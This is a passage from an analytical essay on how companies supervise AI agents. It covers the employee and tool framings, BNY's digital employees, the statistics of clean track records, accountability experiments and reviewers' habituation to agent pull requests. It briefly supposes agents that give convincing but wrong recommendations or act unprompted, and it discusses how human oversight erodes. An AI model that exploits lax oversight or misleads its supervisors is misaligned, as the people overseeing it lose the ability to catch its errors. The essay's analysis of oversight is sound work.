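A system that does no coaching can also make people feel exposed. *CHOIR* (2025) describes a field study of a chatbot that helped university research labs store and find shared knowledge. Students sought private channels for their questions to avoid judgement. The study warns that a record of who asked what could become a form of surveillance, especially in a small group where it is easy to guess who asked. The students were probably more worried about the other people in the lab than about the chatbot.

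When staff move their conversations to private chats, the agent also becomes harder to supervise. If the leads privately decide to postpone a project, the agent may keep reminding everyone of the old deadline, and somebody will have to correct it without explaining why.

### Praise, emojis and comments on tone

People reacted to the same behaviour in opposite ways. The agent's emojis and jokes annoyed one participant, who wanted an impersonal tool and thought companion-like machines would be bad for society. Another said that no real personal assistant sends their boss emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. But a participant in the team that had named the agent and called it "she" trusted it more because it had a personality. The agent's praise made some people uncomfortable, partly because they knew chatbots tend to flatter.

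The agent's comments on tone divided people even more sharply. One participant was "freaked" out when the agent privately objected to a colleague's sarcastic joke, which it had taken seriously. In another team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to "stop talking", and it messaged the lead privately to ask that such feedback be given in private in future. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, and a participant concluded that the agent "has a feeling". The message is weak evidence for that, since a model trained on human writing can write like a hurt colleague whether or not it feels anything.

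Participants also disagreed about whether an agent should correct people at all. Two thought that only people should give feedback on someone's work or career. A manager disagreed, saying that if they behaved badly in the team chat and none of the staff dared to mention it, they would be glad if the agent did. One participant said that people hate being "babysat" by an agent, but also wanted it to challenge them as a good program manager would.

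A person can adjust a private assistant to suit themselves, but everyone in a group chat sees the same emoji from a shared agent. If the emoji are turned off because one colleague finds them insincere, a colleague who finds them friendly loses them too. Qadri and colleagues would leave such choices to each team, but its members would still have to agree.

How the agent was introduced seemed to affect how much people would forgive. One participant, who felt the company had "thrust" it on the team, disliked almost everything it did unprompted. Another, whose team had been experimenting with AI for some time, compared it to a puppy that nobody trusts yet but that has potential. A third team gave it low-risk jobs in its own chat, as it might with a new employee, so mistakes would be easy to correct. Safeguards could also fail if people didn't know about them. One participant complained that nobody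 had agreed to receive the agent's private messages, although the system required teams to opt in. The interviews can't show whether having a choice made people more tolerant, because the teams that chose the agent may already have been enthusiastic.

These opinions may also change with time. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams who worked with an agent that joined their chat unprompted, in weekly sessions over five weeks. Students' trust in AI beforehand did not predict how helpful they found the agent, but they rated it higher in sessions where it contributed more. Some teams had a version that encouraged quiet members to speak, and others had one that questioned quick agreement. Students consistently found the encouraging version less helpful. Yet the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start, and higher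 by the end. The encouragement may have helped them, or they may have bonded over the agent, which some of them called an "annoying cheerleader".

The students chatted for only about ten minutes a week, and their agent kept no memories of them as individuals, so the results may not carry over to an office. But they are a reason to be cautious about the views of the four people who had used Team Agent for a week, which might have been quite different by the fifth month. Staff can also start ignoring an agent before their views have time to change. The students went back to theirs every week, but one participant in the company study started ignoring Team Agent early on, after learning "not to trust it".

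## The view that an agent should be managed like a new employee

A company that hires an accountant normally decides in advance who will supervise them, but nobody had done this for Team Agent. Some management writers argue that companies should introduce an agent the way they would a new employee. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article by a Harvard professor, argues that companies miss out on AI's value because they haven't reorganised work around it. It recommends treating agents "less like new technology and more like employees" by giving each one a specific role and firm limits, making clear who answers for it, and assessing its work regularly. Choosing a role makes managers think about which work should go to people and which to machines. Fuller also expects staff to accept an agent more readily if it solves a problem that already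 annoys them.

*Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, from the human resources research firm Institute for Corporate Productivity (i4cp), gives steps for putting this view into practice. The agent gets the equivalent of a job description, which sets out its task, its limits and when a person must review its work. A named person is responsible for its performance. It starts with limited access, which the company widens only as needed. Staff give it the relevant policies, track its accuracy and how often it passes work to a person, and review its permissions every quarter, because "what works at launch may drift".

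The case for managing an agent like a new employee is strong partly because companies already know how to restrict a newcomer's access, assign a boss and read early work closely. The approach also limits losses through staged autonomy, which means giving an agent easy, low-risk work first and more freedom as it proves reliable, as one team did with Team Agent. Early mistakes do little harm, and the company learns something about the agent before giving it important work.

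But the programme needs a rule for when to stop checking the agent's work. Ferrazzi and Smith warn that someone who treats an agent as an intern may waste time micromanaging tasks it can already do reliably.

### BNY's digital employees

The US bank BNY has taken the comparison further than most companies. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* describes more than 100 "digital employees with distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". Its *Annual Report 2025* puts the number at 134 and explains that each is a system of several agents. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (Axios, 2025) that the bank gives a digital employee a login and an email address so that it "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". According to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025), BNY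 limits this access by separating data by team, and a digital employee that writes a fix for a software fault needs a human manager's approval to apply it.

The fullest account is *The making of a frontier firm*, published by Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools. It describes the bank's first digital employee in payments, which began with one narrow task. Staff had been repairing thousands of payments a day by hand because country codes were missing and addresses were garbled. The digital employee reads the supplier's address on an international payment and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, which country "York" is in. It then checks the country code and passes the corrected payment to a person for review.

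Checks that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open investigations in payments fell by nearly 80%. But Microsoft doesn't report how often the corrections were wrong or how long the reviewers spent on them.

Rachel Lewis, then head of payment operations, oversaw nine digital employees as well as thousands of people, according to *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026). Supervisors like her track volumes, processing times, missed transactions and how often reviewers approve the work on a dashboard. BNY's head of talent is developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to decide whether a job needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. The agency will also handle onboarding and scorecards, and retire a digital employee when a better version is available.

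The approval rate on a scorecard reflects the reviewers as well as the agent. Reviewers at BNY sent back some responses from the payments agent that were not wrong, because they were used to doing the work the old way. Microsoft presents the remedy as what a team would do with any new hire: "coaching, recalibration, retraining". But the problem was the reviewers' habits, so a supervisor who relied on the score alone might have retrained an agent that was already right.

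It is hard to tell how much treating agents like employees contributes to BNY's results. The bank's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Ferrazzi and Smith that the bank monitors digital employees "with the same rigor we expect across our technology estate". Restricted data, logins and a sixteen-step approval process are ordinary ways for a bank to control software. The employee model adds a supervisor who looks after a named agent and regularly reviews its performance.

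### Whether skill at leading people carries over

If agents are like employees, people who manage staff well should also manage agents well. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested something close to this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams.

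The teams solved puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each follower had some clues that nobody else had, and could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues before time ran out and judge the likelihood of each of five possible answers.

Leaders who did well with people usually did well with AI. The correlation between their two average scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after the researchers corrected for measurement error (1 would be a perfect correlation). Puzzle-solving ability and typing speed could explain some of this link, but the researchers had tested both beforehand, and the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after they controlled for them. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below.

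Better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversations, whether their teams were human or AI. Writing more words made no clear difference. Positive language was associated with better results in human teams, but the association was much weaker with AI, so a manager's encouragement may have little effect on an agent.

The experiment was meant as a cheaper test of human leadership, and it covers only a small part of supervising an agent. The AI followers only answered questions about their clues. Leaders never had to check a finished piece of work, correct it, save a lesson or decide how much freedom to allow. The results are a reason to expect that a manager who draws information out of staff will also do so with an agent while planning a task. They don't show that the same manager will notice errors in the agent's finished work, such as £41,000 of missing refunds in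 a sales report.

### How users extend trust in practice

People who use agents heavily seem to give them more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each step, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

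Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because auto-approve changes how a person stops a mistake. If an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a new user can refuse at the permission prompt. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off notices what it is about to do and stops it. Both prevent the mistake, but only the experienced user interrupts a turn. Experienced users may also have learned to recognize problems, or may be giving the agent harder work that needs more help.

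Anthropic concludes that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt the agent to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone.

The figures also don't show that individual users doubled their use of auto-approve. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so a user with 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left before reaching that many sessions, and those who stayed may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may have always wanted auto-approve but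 taken a while to turn it on.

Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower in other fields, because software is unusually easy to test. A legal opinion, for example, can take as much expertise to check as to write.

Data from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models suggest that, unlike managers of new employees, people don't always supervise agents more closely on harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. An AI model made these estimates, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

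Full auto-approve covers every kind of action in a session. Under staged autonomy, an agent would earn each increase in freedom through a record of good work, and the company would have to decide how long that record should be.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a share p of its tasks, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

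(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 clean tasks and about 1% after 300. The agent may be much better than that, but its record is too short to show it. An agent that writes one sales report a week needs seven months to produce 30 clean reports, and even then its failure rate could be nearly one in ten. An agent that handles thousands of invoices a month can reach 300 within days.

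This assumes that whoever checks the work notices every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(nd), because the failures they miss are not recorded.

For example, an analyst checks 300 of the agent's invoices and finds nothing wrong. The finance manager slips 20 faulty invoices into the pile to test how thorough the checks are, and the analyst catches 12, so d is 0.6. The bound is 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. If the agent posts 2,000 invoices a month, as many as 33 could be wrong. The analyst would need to check 500 without finding a fault to lower the bound to 1%. The figure would still be rough, since 20 planted errors are too few to measure d precisely and may be easier to spot than real ones.

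An agent doesn't have to start over after a single mistake. If a checker who catches every error finds one failure in 300 tasks, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate rises from 1%, the figure for no failures, to about 1.6%. The manager should still find out what went wrong, because a wrong bank account matters more than a misspelled street.

No practical trial can rule out very rare disasters. Showing that an agent makes a certain mistake less than once in 100,000 tasks would take 300,000 tasks without that mistake, all perfectly checked. Microsoft says a misrouted payment at BNY can freeze a billion-dollar transfer, so a good record there can't replace limits on what the agent is able to do.

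Managers trust a new accountant without first checking 300 invoices because they have seen the accountant's qualifications and assume that someone who handles ordinary invoices well will probably cope with an unusual one or ask for help. The calculation doesn't support that assumption for an agent, because it applies only to future tasks of the same kinds, in the same proportions, done by the same agent.

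### Uneven ability

Critics of the new-employee approach doubt that success at easy work is good evidence of how an agent will do at hard work. Agents do some hard tasks well and some easy ones badly, in a pattern unlike a person's. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance, so people's intuitions about how its behaviour carries over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a high average score doesn't help much if users can't tell which tasks the agent does badly.

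*Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) gives examples from computer network administration. Its researchers labelled tasks easy, medium or hard in advance. Capable models completed one of the hard tasks, copying a domain's address records, 98% to 100% of the time. On another hard task, working out the smallest set of subnetworks, one of the strongest models scored 80% and most of the models small enough to run locally scored below 20%. An administrator who had watched a model copy address records perfectly would have little reason to expect it to struggle with the subnetworks. Some weaker models also failed at easy comparisons. Llama 3.1 succeeded at two of them 10% and 33% of the time. Stronger models mostly avoided failures on easy tasks, so those failures may become less common as models improve.

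The objection is weaker for office work as a whole, where the difficulty of a task for people is a useful guide to its difficulty for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computer tasks and compared the results with the time a person would need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76% were also hard for agents, compared with 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. Human difficulty is least useful as a guide for easy tasks, where a new employee would start. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. A company that chose a first assignment because any junior could do it might reject an agent that would have been good at something else.

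People are also poor at predicting where an AI system will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw how a person or an AI model had answered one question, without knowing which it was, and guessed whether it would get another right. Their guesses were more accurate for people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. The models in both studies are now old, but the findings concern human expectations, which may have changed less.

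A more recent experiment shows how this could affect a supervisor. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed at a different level for each task. For every 10 percentage points more accurate that participants believed the assistant was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. They then adjusted to what they saw at about half the rate the evidence justified.

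Carrying over some trust from one task to another is sensible when a system that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Adjusting that trust slowly is more worrying, because a supervisor who has watched an agent do easy work well may start it on harder work with too much confidence and take too long to lose it.

A model update creates another difficulty, because the agent with the good record may no longer be the one doing the work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines answers that an older model got right and its successor got wrong. On one set of short programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125. Each update broke 10 to 17 of those answers, or at least 8%, although new versions usually score better overall. The models were small, ran without a reasoning mode and had one attempt at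 each problem, so the larger models that companies use may lose less. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign to identify answers that an update was likely to break, but found none that worked best for every task and update.

An employee who gets better at a job doesn't usually forget how to do part of it overnight. After an update, an agent still has its instruction file but may no longer be as reliable as its past work suggests.

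### Trust by task, earned again after an update

Defenders of the approach can reply that a company can trust an agent with one type of task at a time and make it earn that trust again whenever the model changes. BNY's payments agent fits the first part of this, since correcting addresses well doesn't qualify it to approve loans.

If 15 of the 300 clean invoices were credit notes, the bound on the error rate is 1% for the whole mix but roughly 20% for credit notes. The finance team could let the agent post ordinary invoices and keep checking the credit notes. But reaching 1% for each of five document types would take 1,500 clean examples, and a rare type might never supply its 300. Staff also have to divide the work into types that match the agent's weaknesses, and the network tasks show how misleading a sensible-looking label can be. If the agent fails unexpectedly, staff may need to split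 one type into two.

Checking the agent again after an update can take much less work than the first check. The company can keep the 300 invoices with their accepted answers and run them through the new version before giving it access to the accounts. Software can compare the results in minutes, so a person needs to check only the differences. A company couldn't reasonably ask each new accountant to redo the previous one's last 300 invoices. A difference doesn't always mean that the new version is wrong, because the analyst may have missed mistakes in some of the accepted answers.

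This works best when a task has one right answer and the company can repeat it without consequences. It is harder with sales report commentary, where two good versions may have almost no sentences in common, and harder still with an agent that takes part in a group chat. For those tasks, staff would have to go back to reading the agent's work closely for a while. They also need to know when the model has changed, because i4cp's quarterly review could come almost three months too late.

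## The view that an agent is a tool with a human owner

Critics of comparing agents to employees see an agent as a tool and think a named person should answer for what it does. They think the comparison makes the people around an agent feel less responsible for its work. They want to drop it but keep the safeguards that i4cp recommends for a new agent, such as narrow access and regular checks. Most of these safeguards would work just as well if everyone called the agent software.

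An accountant who pays the same invoice twice may get a warning, lose a bonus or feel embarrassed in front of colleagues. Qadri and colleagues point out that teams hold their members to account in ways that assume people care about their reputation and can feel shame. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it off, but the agent has no pay or career to lose. "It can't be hired or fired," Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG told Rogelberg in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). Kropp concludes that a person has to be responsible.

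Calling an agent an "employee" may make it easier to forget that it is a tool with a human owner. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, says in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) that people who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to believe that Steve did. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) describes a manager whose organisation has an agent named Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

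Another manager told Wiles and her colleagues that nobody would penalise the AI for an error, but also said "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". If everyone there thinks the same way, nobody answers for the error. The researchers call this an "accountability wedge", in which people feel that responsibility has moved to the agent, although only people and the company can face the consequences.

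### Formal and real authority

A manager who approves everything an agent produces may still not control its work. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will usually accept a proposal if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. Superiors with too much to do approve many poor proposals. Superiors also lose control when decisions are urgent, or when several of them share authority and each gains less from stepping in.

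Suppose a finance manager has to approve new suppliers, and an agent recommends one each time. The best supplier would save the company an amount B. The manager investigates well enough to identify that supplier in a share E of decisions. The agent finds its preferred supplier in a share e of decisions, and on average that supplier saves a fraction α of B. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's time, Aghion and Tirole's model gives an expected saving of:

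E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If B is £100,000, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, the expected saving is £20,000 + £57,600, or £77,600. The manager approves every choice, but their own judgement determines only 20% of them. In another 72%, they accept the agent's recommendation because they have no better basis for choosing.

The manager may be right to do this. Investigating twice as often would raise the expected saving to £83,200, so the extra work is worth doing only if it costs less than £5,600 per decision.

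Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI agents imperfectly. In the model, a subordinate may recommend the wrong project out of self-interest, for example because it is less work. An AI agent may recommend the wrong supplier because nobody told it that the company avoids firms with only one factory. Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing useful will say so. In the remaining 8% of the finance manager's decisions, neither the manager nor the agent has identified a good supplier, and in the model nobody chooses one. A real agent might recommend one anyway and give a convincing reason, and a manager who hasn't investigated would probably approve it.

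*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI that helps managers make decisions. It argues that a system can gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. Wiles and her colleagues expected the word "employee" to have a similar effect, by making managers more willing to rely on an agent's work and less willing to check it.

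### An experiment with identical documents

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The organisations that list agents tended to be larger and were more likely than the others to describe AI as a tool (76% against 56%). Many companies therefore describe AI as both a tool and an employee or teammate.

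About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. The human resources managers each received five job descriptions and the finance managers five budgets, all with planted errors. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The documents were the same in each case, but the researchers randomly told each manager one of three things: that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, or that a human employee called Alex had.

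The researchers measured the quality of each review with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of planted errors that a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. They also asked whether the manager wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly every manager did when the request had no effect on their reward, so the researchers asked again and tied reward tickets to the choice. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

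Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts:

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Organisation lists agents: AI tool | Organisation lists agents: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
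| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Requested another review when it could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In that group, the F1 score fell by about 16%, and requests for another review rose by about 44%. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), the Harvard Business Review article about the study, reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors. This figure probably differs from the 16% because the F1 score also counts false alarms. The article's figures for responsibility match those in the table. Even after the shift, these managers gave themselves about 42 points of responsibility and the AI system about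 27.

For most managers in the experiment, the label made little difference, and these results come from a minority. Some accounts leave that out, including BCG's summary of the article and *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026), an essay for MIT Technology Review. O'Donnell tells readers they would probably do a worse job if they treated an agent as a coworker.

Managers who thought Alex was a human employee reviewed the documents about as well as those who thought they had used a tool. This suggests that delegating to an employee doesn't in itself make managers careless, and that people may check an "AI employee's" work less carefully than they would check a tool's or a colleague's.

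Managers missed most of the planted errors whatever the researchers told them. This is a bigger problem, and a company would still have it if it stopped calling its agents employees.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

An average effect of about zero doesn't rule out an effect in part of the sample. Calling the AI an employee lowered the F1 score by 0.069 in organisations that list agents and raised it by 0.015 in the others, an increase small enough to be chance. If the first group is 23% of the sample, the average change is 0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015, or about −0.004, which matches the reported average.

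But researchers who find no average effect can keep dividing their sample until some group shows one. If a label has no effect and they run 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. So it matters whether Wiles and colleagues chose this group in advance.

They registered the study on January 6, 2026, three days before the experiment began. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about how companies should govern AI, and attitudes to AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts or responsibility. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't confirm that the researchers planned to examine this group. But they asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also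 offer a plausible explanation for the pattern, that managers are more likely to take "AI employees" seriously if their own company has some.

Some of the findings are stronger than others. If the label affected both groups of managers equally, chance would produce a gap this large between them about 0.4% of the time for requests for another review, 3% for the F1 score and 6% for the responsibility managers gave themselves. These are rough figures calculated from the paper's estimates. A common correction for testing five outcomes lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%, which only the gap in requests would meet.

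The requests are also the hardest finding to interpret. Kropp described them to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". But the rules rewarded managers for asking for help when they had caught fewer than half the errors, and the average manager in this group had caught well under half. Their requests matched their performance better when they thought an AI employee had written the documents. Asking for help after a poor review is sensible, although it takes up a colleague's time.

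The group of managers from organisations that list agents was also small. If they made up 23% of the final sample, only about 60 of them saw each label.

The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". In the finance version, managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, reported to them and appeared on the organisation chart. A manager might check ALEX-3's work less carefully because six months on the team suggests it is reliable. The description is realistic, since companies that put an agent on the chart probably change several of these things at once. But changing only the name might have a smaller effect.

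The researchers also did not randomly choose which organisations listed agents. Managers in those organisations were more often below director level (43% against 30%), and junior managers may respond differently to the label. The researchers found that daily AI use, company size and working in the technology industry did not explain the pattern, but they report no check for seniority.

The result is strong enough to justify easy precautions, such as dropping a job title, but too weak for a company to expect much improvement from that alone. The evidence that the title helps is also weak. Kropp says managers hoped it would make staff more willing to use AI. It didn't in the experiment, though about 90% of managers already wanted to use AI, which left little room for an increase. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs, but the March draft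 of the paper found no such effect.

### What an owner needs

Kropp doesn't object to naming agents or putting them on the org chart, as long as companies manage the effect on staff. Wiles told Dunham that the important thing is for a person to own every agent and be held responsible if it does something wrong. Fuller, who favours treating agents like employees, also wants people to stay responsible for oversight and risk. The two sides largely agree that agents need a human owner, even though they disagree about whether to call them employees.

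However, having an owner may not be enough. ALEX-3 already reported to the manager, who had to sign off its documents, and managers in organisations that list agents still checked less well. But nobody told them that they would answer for errors they missed, and they had little to lose by missing them. Researchers could test the idea by giving only some managers that warning. Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies also set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and design requests for further review so that they add to the owner's check instead of replacing it.

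Owners may also check too little for rational reasons. *Delegation and Verification under AI* describes a mathematical model in which workers bear the burden of checking while their employer judges them by results. In the model, some workers delegate too much and check too little even though they have no psychological bias. Suppose an analyst owns the invoice agent but has a daily target for invoices cleared. Each careful check makes the target harder to reach. Giving the analyst time to check would probably help more than renaming the agent.

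An owner also needs to be able to change the agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition of its own is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its goal, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. In many companies, the IT department or an outside supplier will control these settings. If the analyst can't change the threshold at which the agent passes an invoice to a person, they may have to answer for a setting that someone else chose.

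The owner must also be free to reject the agent's work. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In the healthcare cases, AI suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and clinicians judged and overrode it as a normal part of their job. In the management cases, organisations expected staff to follow the system's recommendations and justify any departure from them. If owners must write an explanation whenever they overrule the agent but not when they accept its work, they will probably accept more of it, including work they doubt.

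Being responsible inside the company is different from being legally liable. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers ways to find unapproved agents on company computers, includes a sample notice for staff. An earlier version of the notice told staff they remained responsible for anything an agent did on their computer, but that sentence was removed because it might misstate the law in some countries. In France, for example, an employee's liability to their employer is limited, and the employer is liable to outsiders for what its employees do. If an agent there pays the wrong supplier, the owner may have to explain the mistake to their manager, but the unpaid supplier would normally seek payment from the company.

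### Agents that act without being asked

Qadri and colleagues object that a person using an ordinary tool starts the action, sets its limits and is responsible for the result, whereas Team Agent often acted without being asked. They conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" describes such an agent well.

Yet people can be responsible for what a machine does even when they didn't start it. A landlord is responsible for a faulty boiler that comes on by itself at night. Similarly, an owner could have been responsible for the bug reports in which Team Agent tagged a vice-president, and could have told it to stop after the first.

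The objection is more convincing for mistakes that an owner could not have foreseen. A boiler can go wrong in only a few ways, and an engineer can inspect it for most of them. An owner could hardly have predicted that Team Agent would share an unfinished poster, or kept track of everything colleagues taught it. The owner could insist on approving every lesson, but then colleagues could not correct the agent without waiting.

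The tool view suits C3 AI's invoice agent better, because it waits for an analyst to forward an invoice. When a team agent has a named owner, colleagues know whom to call after a mistake, but the owner has little control over what the agent does before then. One participant in Qadri's study had to "watch its every action at the moment". An owner who did that for an agent active in several chats all day would have little time for other work.

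## The view that routine checks should pass from people to software

No owner can watch everything a busy agent does, and some developers and AI companies think people shouldn't try. They argue that people who have to approve every step stop reading what they approve, so companies should leave routine checks to software and save human attention for the agent's plans, for exceptions and for changes that could do serious damage. The software can apply a fixed rule, such as holding back any payment over £10,000. It can also be an automated checker, a program, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

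*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the argument by comparing two safeguards for the same agent, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. Although the second looks safer, its routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. The paper tests this idea with a model of a tired reviewer, not with real people. But attention is also short in real workplaces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

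Psychologists call it habituation when a person pays less attention after many similar requests have turned out to be harmless. Bainbridge was writing about watching a quiet display in a control room for half an hour, but people review an agent's work over months and can usually take breaks.

### Seven months of reviews

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in public software projects. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, making 11,429 reviews in all. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

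| Measure | Earlier | Later | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth of each person's reviews |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median delay before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

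Reviewers approved more and wrote about 22% fewer comments. The delay was longer, but it starts when the agent submits the pull request and includes any time in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily read more slowly. Yu and colleagues think people had longer queues and spent less time reading, but they didn't measure reading time.

The rise in approvals is also smaller for a typical reviewer. The figures in the table pool everyone's reviews, so a person with 200 reviews counts 20 times as much as a person with ten. With each reviewer counted equally, approval rose from 30.5% in the first half to 36.6% in the second. About half the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

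Habituation is one explanation for the rise in approvals. Another is that the agents improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more. The companies behind all four main agents released updates during 2025.

To find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. Approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1% by June, and approval of agents' work had risen to 41.7% by July. General leniency can't explain these opposite trends, but the comparison doesn't show whether agents had improved or reviewers had grown used to their work, because either would produce the same pattern.

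Other checks have similar limits. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing easier ones, but changes of the same size could have been better written. Approval followed the number of agents' pull requests a person had reviewed more closely than the date, but the two are hard to separate because that number rises over time. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which makes it unlikely that one improved agent was responsible, though all three could have improved at once.

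Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and the researchers argue that someone with good reason to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting just as closely. This argument isn't convincing, because people comment mostly on problems, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, makes carelessness look less likely. The researchers expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers got used to the agents, but found no steady decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. The average comment had 17.6 words in a reviewer's first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. The researchers confirmed that approval of agents' pull requests rose, but called the rise small. They found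 no clear trend in approval of people's pull requests, whereas the first paper reported a fall.

People clearly reviewed agents' work more lightly over time, but it is unclear whether they reviewed it too lightly. The best way to settle that would be data on faults that turned up after approval, which neither study has.

### Clicking through permission prompts

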